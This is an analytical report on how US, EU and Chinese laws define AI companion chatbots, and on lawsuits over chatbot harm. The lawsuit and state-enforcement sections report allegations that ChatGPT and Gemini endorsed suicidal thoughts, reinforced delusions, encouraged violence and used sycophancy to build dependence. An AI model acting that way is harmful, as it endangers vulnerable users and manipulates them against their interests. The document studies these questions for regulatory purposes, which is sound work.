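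ChatGPT remembers users and will discuss their personal lives for as long as they like. It is harder to decide whether it asks unprompted emotional questions. If a user writes that her dog has died and ChatGPT asks how she is coping, she raised the subject but didn't ask for a question about her feelings, and the law covers questions that go beyond "a direct response to a user prompt". A developer could also take its product outside the definition by training the model to stop asking such questions, even if the same people kept confiding in it.

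"Designed to simulate" is a test of intent, although the Future of Privacy Forum classifies this law as behaviour-based. One of the exclusions also tests intent, since it covers any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. That wording favours the makers of general-purpose assistants. OpenAI could cite its statements that ChatGPT is for making progress and solving problems. The state could reply with Sam Altman's promise that ChatGPT would act like a friend if users wanted it to. In a case about Copilot, it could cite Microsoft's phrase "your AI companion".

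Covered companies have two main duties to both adults and children. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires companies to notify users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

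### The GUARD Act moves from intent to behaviour

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18, so a company that misjudged the Act's definition could lose all its teenage users or face heavy fines. The Senate committee sent the full chamber a document, the U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2025), that contains both the original bill and its replacement.

The October 2025 version defined a companion as a chatbot that gave human-like responses and was "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, therapy or "interpersonal or emotional interaction". EFF, a digital rights group, objected that this definition would easily cover general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, because a company that trains an assistant to respond kindly to grief has arguably designed it to facilitate emotional interaction, even if it did not intend to build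 a companion.

The committee struck out the whole text, and the definition in the version reported on 11 May 2026 does not mention design. Under that definition, a chatbot is a companion if it does either of two things "in a manner that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". The first is to show persistent signs of affection or attachment towards the user, or to engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The second is to present a lasting persona and hold itself out as "a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity".

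The persona test describes Character.AI well. The disclosure test could apply much more widely, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all respond when people disclose their feelings. Its reach depends heavily on whether "sustained" applies to "emotional interaction" as well as to "interpersonal relationship". If it doesn't, one long night of venting to ChatGPT might be enough for it to count as a companion.

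The bill's definition describes what happens in some conversations, but its ban applies to the whole product, since a company would have to stop minors from using "any AI companion" it offers. ChatGPT could meet the definition with one user in a hundred and only help the rest with spreadsheets. The bill does not specify how often a chatbot must behave like a companion to count as one. A company could perhaps avoid this problem by offering minors a separate version that declines emotional conversation.

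Some descriptions of the bill do not match its current wording. Under the Senate's current text, a chatbot could qualify as a companion because of how it behaves, even if nobody designed it for empathy. EFF acknowledges that the amended definition is narrower but still describes companions as systems "designed to simulate" emotional interaction. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, similarly calls them chatbots "designed to show empathy".

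Some state proposals still use the intent-based definition. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), published before the rewrite, lists such bills in Oklahoma, Missouri, Hawaii, Virginia and Florida.

### Laws that cover conversation in general

Some states' laws cover chatbots without requiring any sign of a relationship. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by September and finds that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) leaves Connecticut out of this broad group and describes the other four states' laws as covering conversational AI services that are open to the public and primarily simulate human conversation.

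The two summaries, both written by lawyers, agree on four states. Connecticut's place is uncertain, possibly because its restrictions work differently from the other states'. According to Tobey and colleagues, a company there may not offer a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Capability therefore determines whether a company may offer the bot to minors, whatever role capability plays in the definition of a companion. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) reports that Newsom feared the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban".

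The word "primarily" in Eichen and Leong's description could also matter. It would be hard to argue that ChatGPT does not primarily simulate conversation, because it communicates almost entirely that way. The maker of an image editor with a chat box would have a better argument. At least until a company invokes an exception, nobody in these states has to decide whether ChatGPT can meet a social need or was designed to be a friend, which makes the laws easier to apply to general-purpose assistants.

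All 12 laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add duties towards minors, and several of these include measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. The details vary a good deal. Washington's law requires companies to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. Oregon's requires clinical expertise in deciding what to do when a user remains suicidal after receiving crisis information. Colorado's requires "reasonable measures" against responses to minors that simulate "emotional dependence", and in August the state's attorney general proposed rules explaining how the state would judge those measures. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect in September, and the other nine start in 2027.

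### California and New York take different routes in 2026

Newsom signed California's second companion chatbot law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), on 10 September 2026. It gives "companion chatbot" the same meaning as SB 243, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Eichen and Leong therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Legislators may have had a narrower category in mind. In June, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) described companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" to provide emotional support, friendship or romance, although the statute's definition does not depend on marketing.

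From July 2027, companies that let children use a covered chatbot will have new duties. They must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, giving "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, or claiming to understand a child through a special relationship. By default, memory of past conversations and push notifications will be off, and a child's use will be limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, and larger companies must also undergo independent audits. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

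SB 1119 requires companies to either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. A company that excludes children avoids most of the other duties. The law also repeals SB 243's special rules for known minors. The repeal takes effect in January 2027, but the main replacements start in July, so the text appears to leave a six-month gap in which only the general protections apply.

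New York changed the definition of a companion with S9051B. The later text of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a written or spoken interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all do that, whether the user wants comfort or help with a tax form. The bill's first print, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), used the word "chatbot", which sounds broader than "AI companion". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

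The law's definition of covered companions also includes AI companions as the 2025 law defines them. It adopts the paragraphs that describe a companion but not the one that lists the exclusions, so a company can't rely on the exception for products "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency or research.

S9051B restricts 12 "unsafe" features. They are outputs or designs that:

- suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
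- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present its outputs as personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flatter the user or show sycophancy
- raise or ask about the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt
- use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before
- deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature
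- simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation
- endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol
- encourage secrecy about the conversations, isolation, or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults
- put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
- contain, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

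Several of New York's restrictions are stricter than California's. California targets excessive flattery, while New York sets no threshold and does not define sycophancy, which researchers measure in very different ways. California also lets a parent turn memory back on. In New York, a chatbot tutor that remembered a pupil mentioning dyslexia last week could be using health information from an earlier session. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

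The law allows a company to provide these features only after an approved or reasonable age check has established that the user is not a minor. This goes further than the ban for children described in news coverage, because an adult who has not been through the check should also get the restricted version. Ticking a box to say "I am over 18" is not enough. The law places no limit on flattery or simulated affection for verified adults, so it does little for adults who come to rely on an assistant. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

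### "Used only for" and "unable to respond"

A broad definition of a companion chatbot can still leave out many products if its exclusions are also broad. California's SB 243 excludes a bot that is "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, "productivity and analysis related to source information", internal research or technical assistance. A California State Assembly analysis of a July 2025 version of the bill listed only customer service as an exclusion, so the Assembly added or accepted the productivity language late in the process.

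"Used only for" refers to a product's actual use, but the statute doesn't specify whose use counts. If every user's conversations count, one employee could bring an office assistant within the law by telling it about his divorce. If the operator's purpose counts, the exclusion depends on intent, even though the law is based on what a chatbot can do. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many bills leave this unresolved because they don't specify whether a product's primary purpose is decisive. ChatGPT would have trouble qualifying for the exclusion under either reading, because OpenAI recommends it for pep talks as well as productivity.

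S9051B excludes systems that a company provides solely for customer service, or for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside" that purpose. The exclusion therefore depends on what the system can do, which an investigator can quickly test by asking it about loneliness. A general-purpose model, even one labeled a research tool, qualifies only if the company has blocked all other topics. The GUARD Act has a similar exclusion, with the added condition that the chatbot's responses be "limited to contextualized replies".

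California's SB 243 includes such a test in its exclusion for video game characters, which applies only if they "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on subjects unrelated to the game. The law's productivity exclusion has no such condition, and a company could argue that the difference was deliberate. SB 243 also excludes stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. A software update that gave a smart speaker memory and a warmer voice could therefore remove it from the exclusion.

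The table applies each definition to four products. For this comparison, the office assistant is part of word-processing and email software, the tutor is a general language model with teaching instructions and a memory of each pupil, and the customer service bot can discuss only orders and refunds. The entries are interpretations of the wording, and a court could disagree.

| Law or bill | ChatGPT | Office assistant | Homework tutor | Customer service bot |
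|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Probably covered | Depends on whose use counts | Probably covered if it chats freely | Excluded |
| California, SB 1119 | Probably covered | Excluded if an employer provides it only to staff for work | Probably covered, unless a college provides it only for education | Excluded |
| New York, 2025 law | Disputable | Excluded | Probably not covered | Excluded |
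| GUARD Act, original | Disputable | Probably not covered | Depends on its design | Excluded |
| GUARD Act, amended | Possibly covered because of emotional conversations | Possible, but less likely | Possibly covered if it plays a lasting character | Excluded |
| Broad state laws | Covered | A business exception may apply | Covered unless an exception for narrow functions applies | Excluded |
| New York, S9051B | Covered | Excluded for employees, but covered for personal users if it can change the subject | Covered if it can change the subject | Excluded |

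The customer service bot is excluded in every case only because it cannot discuss anything else. EFF worries that, under the amended GUARD Act, a customer service bot with wider conversational abilities might qualify as a companion by responding sympathetically to an angry customer. For the office assistant, restrictions can depend as much on who the customer is as on the software. Under S9051B, an accountant could use the same assistant without restrictions at her firm, but her personal subscription would be restricted until she passed an age check.

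Homework tutors are probably the hardest case. Children use them, often alone and in the evening, and encouragement is part of tutoring. None of the exclusions in S9051B mentions teaching. A company could call tutoring "research or technical assistance", but it would still have to stop the tutor from answering when a pupil says that nobody at school likes her.

### The dispute over carve-outs

Companies have tried to influence these exclusions, which often matter more to them than the definition. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with a law that Oregon had just passed. The six bills closely resembled Oregon's law but shared several changes. Every bill but the one in Georgia exempted chatbots housed within another service. The bills also limited lawsuits, and the strictest let only the attorney general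 enforce the law. They restricted when a company has to treat a user as a child. In Arizona, the extra duties applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", which would leave out a child using a chatbot without an account.

The exemption for chatbots inside other services is the most important one for general-purpose assistants, because companies build these assistants into search engines, messaging apps and office software. Transformer noted that the exemption could cover Google and Meta. A teenager who confided in a chatbot inside a messaging app could then have less protection than one who used the same model in a standalone app.

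Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported in September that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many state bills, and that some of those already enacted would exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who campaigned for a different bill in Hawaii, told Transformer that such laws would let legislators feel they had fixed the problem while minors remained unprotected.

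The industry responded mainly through the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI. Its vice president Koustubh Bagchi said he had not seen any model bill. He described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it works with lawmakers on individual provisions, and that consistency could by itself produce similar wording in several states. The group also objected to the rules on minors, arguing that even Hawaii's standard of "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" could push companies to check ages or collect too much data about users. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role.

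Google probably influenced several bills, given their similar wording and the company's public support, but this evidence doesn't show who wrote each exemption. The final laws can also differ from the March texts. By September, all six states except Arizona had enacted a chatbot law, and Tobey and colleagues found that Hawaii's was the only one of the 12 without exceptions for business or other narrow uses. Hawaii's legislators either removed the exemptions from the March bill or passed a different bill.

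### Congress and federal pre-emption

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, sponsored by Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote in late June. If both chambers passed it and the president signed it, it would take effect 180 days later. In November, senators were trying to pass online safety measures through the annual defence bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The measure already attached was a different Hawley bill, which would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue online platforms.

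Other proposals are competing for Congress's time. In August, a Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills that dealt partly with AI chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the bills were likely to clash with a package that the House had already passed and that several senators called "toothless".

The GUARD Act would leave in place any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as it does. Other federal plans would pre-empt (override) state rules. President Trump warned states against regulating AI in December 2025, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that they were increasingly doing it. Trump's executive order on state AI laws has an exception for child safety, as JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) explains. The exception should help S9051B and SB 1119.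 It is less clearly relevant to New York's 2025 law, which protects users of every age and has no special rules for children.

An executive order cannot do as much as an act of Congress, and several draft bills have gone further. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan to block state AI laws for three years. The same month, the White House offered to support federal online safety laws and age verification in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, 2026). A Senate draft in September combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The dispute was still going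 on at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC, a privacy organisation, had contested every federal move towards pre-emption since the previous December.

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, opened an investigation into how AI chatbots affect children, after parents whose children had died or harmed themselves testified to legislators. The investigation does not create a federal definition of a companion. The FTC also has a part in deciding which state AI laws survive, because the executive order instructed it to issue a policy statement by 11 March 2026 on when federal law overrides them.

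## Intended purpose and foreseeable use in EU law, Chinese rules and lawsuits

American chatbot laws start by defining which products they cover. Other laws focus more on how people use a product, but they differ on whether the provider's intentions should determine how the law treats it. A product's intended purpose is the use its provider says it is made for. Its foreseeable use is any use the provider could reasonably expect, intended or not.

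A screwdriver is intended for turning screws, but its maker can easily foresee that people will open paint tins with it. If the shaft snaps and injures someone opening a tin, the maker can argue under a test of intended purpose that the packaging says the tool is for screws. Under a test of foreseeable use, the question is whether the maker should have made the shaft stronger or warned people. The distinction is harder to apply to ChatGPT, because its intended purpose includes some emotional support. Emotional reliance is not part of that purpose, but OpenAI can clearly foresee it, since the company publishes estimates of how many users show signs of it.

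### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The definition covers the provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and public statements, so Microsoft's phrase "your AI companion" could count towards Copilot's intended purpose. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

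Intended purpose matters most in deciding whether a system is high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. The Act's list of high-risk purposes includes screening job applicants, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. If a system isn't high-risk, these rules don't require its provider to study how people misuse it, even if the misuse is common.

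The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include companionship, so the classification does not separate Replika from ChatGPT. Selling an app as a simulated girlfriend does not make it high-risk. A chatbot sold to treat depression might be high-risk as a medical device. One that infers emotions from the sound of a user's voice might also be, because the Act lists emotion recognition based on biometric data, but inferring emotions from typed words would not count. A person cannot make ChatGPT high-risk by using it as a therapist. A business that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on a provider's duties, but this rule does not apply to people's private use of AI.

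The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply according to a system's intended purpose, but the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. These models can perform many different tasks, so no single intended purpose could define them. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training content, however people later use the models. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) therefore oversimplifies when it contrasts the AI Act, which it describes as applying according to intended purpose, with California's SB 243, which depends on what a chatbot can do.

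Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Systemic risks include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health that could spread widely, so dependence among millions of users could in principle qualify. However, the code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025 concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It mainly describes manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, so a user who can't get to sleep without talking to Gemini doesn't fit the description well.

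### Do the EU's bans reach emotional reliance?

The AI Act also bans some practices in AI systems of every category. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both can apply when a system has the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, even if that was not the objective, but they also require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

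These conditions make the bans hard to apply to reliance. For the ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to show that a technique impaired a user's ability to make an informed decision and led to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Flattery might do this in a single case, for example by persuading a woman to break off contact with her sister. But reliance usually grows through many small decisions to open an app, none of which looks harmful. The word "purposefully" also makes the ban harder to apply, because a company could reply that its model learned to flatter by accident.

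The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies whatever technique is used, but it doesn't mention loneliness. A bereaved man of 80 might be covered because of his age, but a bereaved 40-year-old would have to argue that loneliness is a "social situation". The Act's examples of such situations are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

The Act's transparency rules are easier to apply but less relevant. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty covers both ChatGPT and Replika, but people can rely emotionally on something they know is software.

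### The EU timetable and the Digital Fairness Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans began to apply in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the transparency rules, the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models, and most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Postponement matters much less for assistants than for hiring software, because assistants mostly fall outside the high-risk category.

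The planned Digital Fairness Act could do more about reliance. The Commission wants it to be a consumer law covering manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year. A rule on addictive design could apply to any product with the relevant features, including a general-purpose assistant. But legislators would have to decide whether those features include a warm voice or memory of past conversations, which also make an assistant more useful.

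The European Parliament has also shown some interest in a separate category for companions. In November 2025, it adopted a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions.

Foreseeable use has a larger role in EU law when someone seeks compensation for harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, into national law. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use as well as how the maker presented it. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as death and physical injury, but only for products that reach the market after the December 2026 deadline. A user who became ill after months of dependence on an assistant could therefore have a claim if they could show that a defect caused the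 illness, even if the company had never intended the assistant as a companion.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

China has issued rules specifically about emotional dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published them on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The rules cover AI systems that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles in "continuous emotional interactions with users", according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

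A general-purpose assistant could meet that definition with some users and not others. A student who asks Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose assistant, to explain a chemistry problem is not having an emotional interaction with it. But if she talks to it every night about her parents' divorce, that is probably a continuous emotional interaction, whatever ByteDance calls the product. The definition leaves open whether such conversations bring the whole service within the rules, and the amended GUARD Act in the United States leaves a similar question open.

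The draft rules seemed to reach further than the final ones. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) described the draft as covering services that include AI companions, personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots. The draft's definition required emotional interaction but, unlike the final one, did not require it to be continuous. The final wording may therefore exclude an assistant that occasionally sympathises with a user, but it is much less likely to exclude one that remembers users and discusses their feelings for months.

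Under China's final rules, AI tools may not "excessively cater to users" or "induce emotional dependence or addiction", according to a translation in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*. They also may not damage users' real relationships. These restrictions cover adults as well as children, whereas New York's S9051B lets companies flatter adults who have passed an age check. Xinhua reports that the Chinese rules also bar services from generating content that could encourage minors to behave unsafely, provoke extreme emotional reactions in them or promote harmful habits. TechRadar says the rules restrict romantic relationships between AI and children.

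Some requirements concern how companies build their services. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026) classifies Article 10 as a design requirement. The draft required companies to be able to protect users' mental health and warn of dependence, and forbade them to make replacing social contact a design goal. It also proposed a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a reminder appears, but it is much harder to show that a service "induced" dependence in someone who may already have been isolated. Researchers have struggled to answer that question in month-long randomised trials.

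Providers that do not comply are liable, Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. By mid-August, the rules were already affecting China's companion industry, TechRadar reported. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all have platforms for creating AI companions, and such chatbots now have to undergo safety evaluations. These early effects concern products made for companionship, so they give little indication of how regulators will treat an assistant such as Doubao. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence and cybersecurity among the risks that had become more prominent as these services grew. But the regulator also says it wants the industry to develop.

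### Foreseeable use in American product liability

In the United States, people who believe a chatbot harmed them have mostly relied on product liability law, which covers injuries caused by defective products. By September 2026, NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many involving children.

The rules vary by state. In California, where many of the cases against OpenAI are pending, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Plaintiffs can instead argue that the design's risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a risk it knew or should have known about.

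None of these tests depends on whether a chatbot is an assistant or a companion. Marketing still matters because it affects what consumers expect, but a company can't escape liability just by calling its chatbot a productivity tool.

Companies can argue instead that a chatbot is not a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) trace how courts have handled similar arguments about apps. In 2022, a Florida court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product because the claim concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida took the same approach to Character.AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide. Mondaq's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that, under the ruling, the app is a product if the alleged defect is in its design, but not if it is in ideas or expressions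 within the app. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) adds that the judge rejected a blanket argument about software and looked at how the app functioned.

*Garcia* concerned a companion app, but its reasoning would apply equally to ChatGPT. Its authority is limited because the judge was deciding whether the case could continue, not whether Character.AI had caused the boy's death, and courts in other states don't have to follow her ruling. The family settled in January 2026, so no jury decided the claim.

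### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that he started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. They also allege that its conversations with him contributed directly to his death. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* accuses the company of defective design and failure to warn, and brings each claim under both negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

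If the allegations are accurate, Adam first used ChatGPT for the kind of purpose OpenAI sells it for. His parents need to show that the company could have foreseen people using it as a confidant, and that a defect or missing warning made this use dangerous and contributed to his death. They do not need to show that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to be used this way.

OpenAI's concern in 2024 that users could become dependent on GPT-4o may help the family argue that the harm was foreseeable, but foreseeing dependence is not the same as foreseeing that a conversation would contribute to a suicide. The family also alleges that a safer design was possible. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claim in the complaint that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations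 about self-harm.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In November 2025, it argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). OpenAI also said in its filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The misuse argument is weaker under a test of foreseeable use than under one of intended purpose, because a use can be foreseeable even if it breaks the product's terms. A jury could still decide that the warnings and referrals were adequate, or that ChatGPT did not cause the death.

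No court has made findings on these questions so far. In February, Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated *Raine* with other cases against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that there were twelve cases in all and that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The order is procedural and does not support either side's account. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the same proceeding.

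One decision may not settle the other lawsuits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of a man who had killed his mother and then himself. The suit concerned his suicide, while an existing state case concerned ChatGPT's alleged part in his mother's death. OpenAI could be liable in one case and not in the other, because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which particular risk the company knew about.

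### The Gavalas family's suit against Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026, alleging that his son had developed a relationship with Gemini and that two months of conversations drew him into an imagined war, encouraged violence and ended in his death. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes the case as apparently the first wrongful death suit over Gemini. The family wants damages and a court order requiring Google to add safety features to Gemini, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. Such an order would change a general-purpose assistant without requiring a court to classify it as a companion.

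Google responded that Gemini had made clear that it was AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. A spokesperson described the conversations as part of a long fantasy role-play and said that Google's models generally handle such conversations well but are not perfect. If Gemini did both, Gavalas received two of the protections that American chatbot laws most often require. This would suggest that disclosure and referral are not always enough, but it would not show that Google was liable.

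In May 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case. The company argued that the claims are really about Gemini's output, even though the complaint contains allegations about design. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports Google's view that such claims raise difficult questions under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. When ruling on a request to dismiss, a court decides whether the law allows the claims, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

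This argument could determine how far product liability can address emotional reliance. Memory, a spoken voice and a training reward based on users' ratings are all design choices, but users experience a model's warmth almost entirely through its words. A company could defend flattery as speech if a court treats each reply as expression, even though the company's training made flattery more likely. If the court instead treats the tendency to flatter as part of the design, a family could challenge it without asking for a ruling on every sentence.

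The judge in *Garcia* avoided much of this problem by saying she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. FIRE, an American free-speech group, objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she gave the constitutional question only cursory attention. The objection has some force, since a law that penalised a chatbot for discussing death at all would also restrict information that adults have good reasons to seek. It is less persuasive when the challenge is to, for example, how the company weights its reward signals.

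### Reliance without injury

Product liability is poorly suited to reliance that has not led to a serious injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addiction to a platform because New York product liability law requires physical injury. Under that rule, a woman who had given up her friends for ChatGPT but was physically unharmed would probably have no product liability claim, even if her dependence was foreseeable and the company could have prevented it.

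State governments can use consumer protection law instead. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and build dependency.

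These too are allegations, and the states would have to connect the flattery to what OpenAI knew or promised. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update suggests that the flattery was less deliberate than alleged. A claim about misleading statements also gives a company a reason to change them, which may be cheaper than changing the assistant.

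## Detecting reliance in conversations and responding to it

Helping people who rely on an assistant means changing how it behaves with them. A use-based safeguard is a protection that depends on how a person and a chatbot interact, whatever the product's category. It consists of a signal the system can observe, a threshold for acting on it, and a response. The simplest example is a break reminder, where the signal is session length, the threshold might be two hours, and the response is a message the user can dismiss.

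Claude has a similar safeguard for suicide and self-harm. According to *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025), a summary of a post by Anthropic, a classifier checks conversations for signs of either risk and triggers a banner with helplines. Someone may reveal suicidal thoughts in a single message, but emotional reliance is usually a pattern across many conversations.

### What one message can show

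The table sets out the main signals of reliance, what a system would need to see to detect them, and some harmless explanations.

| Signal | What the system must see | Harmless explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that only the chatbot will do | One message and its context | A joke, gratitude or fiction |
| Distress when a conversation ends or the service fails | One message for the reaction, several occasions for a pattern | Lost work or a missed deadline |
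| Withdrawal from other people | Conversations over weeks, or the user's own account | Illness, a move, or friends the user never mentions |
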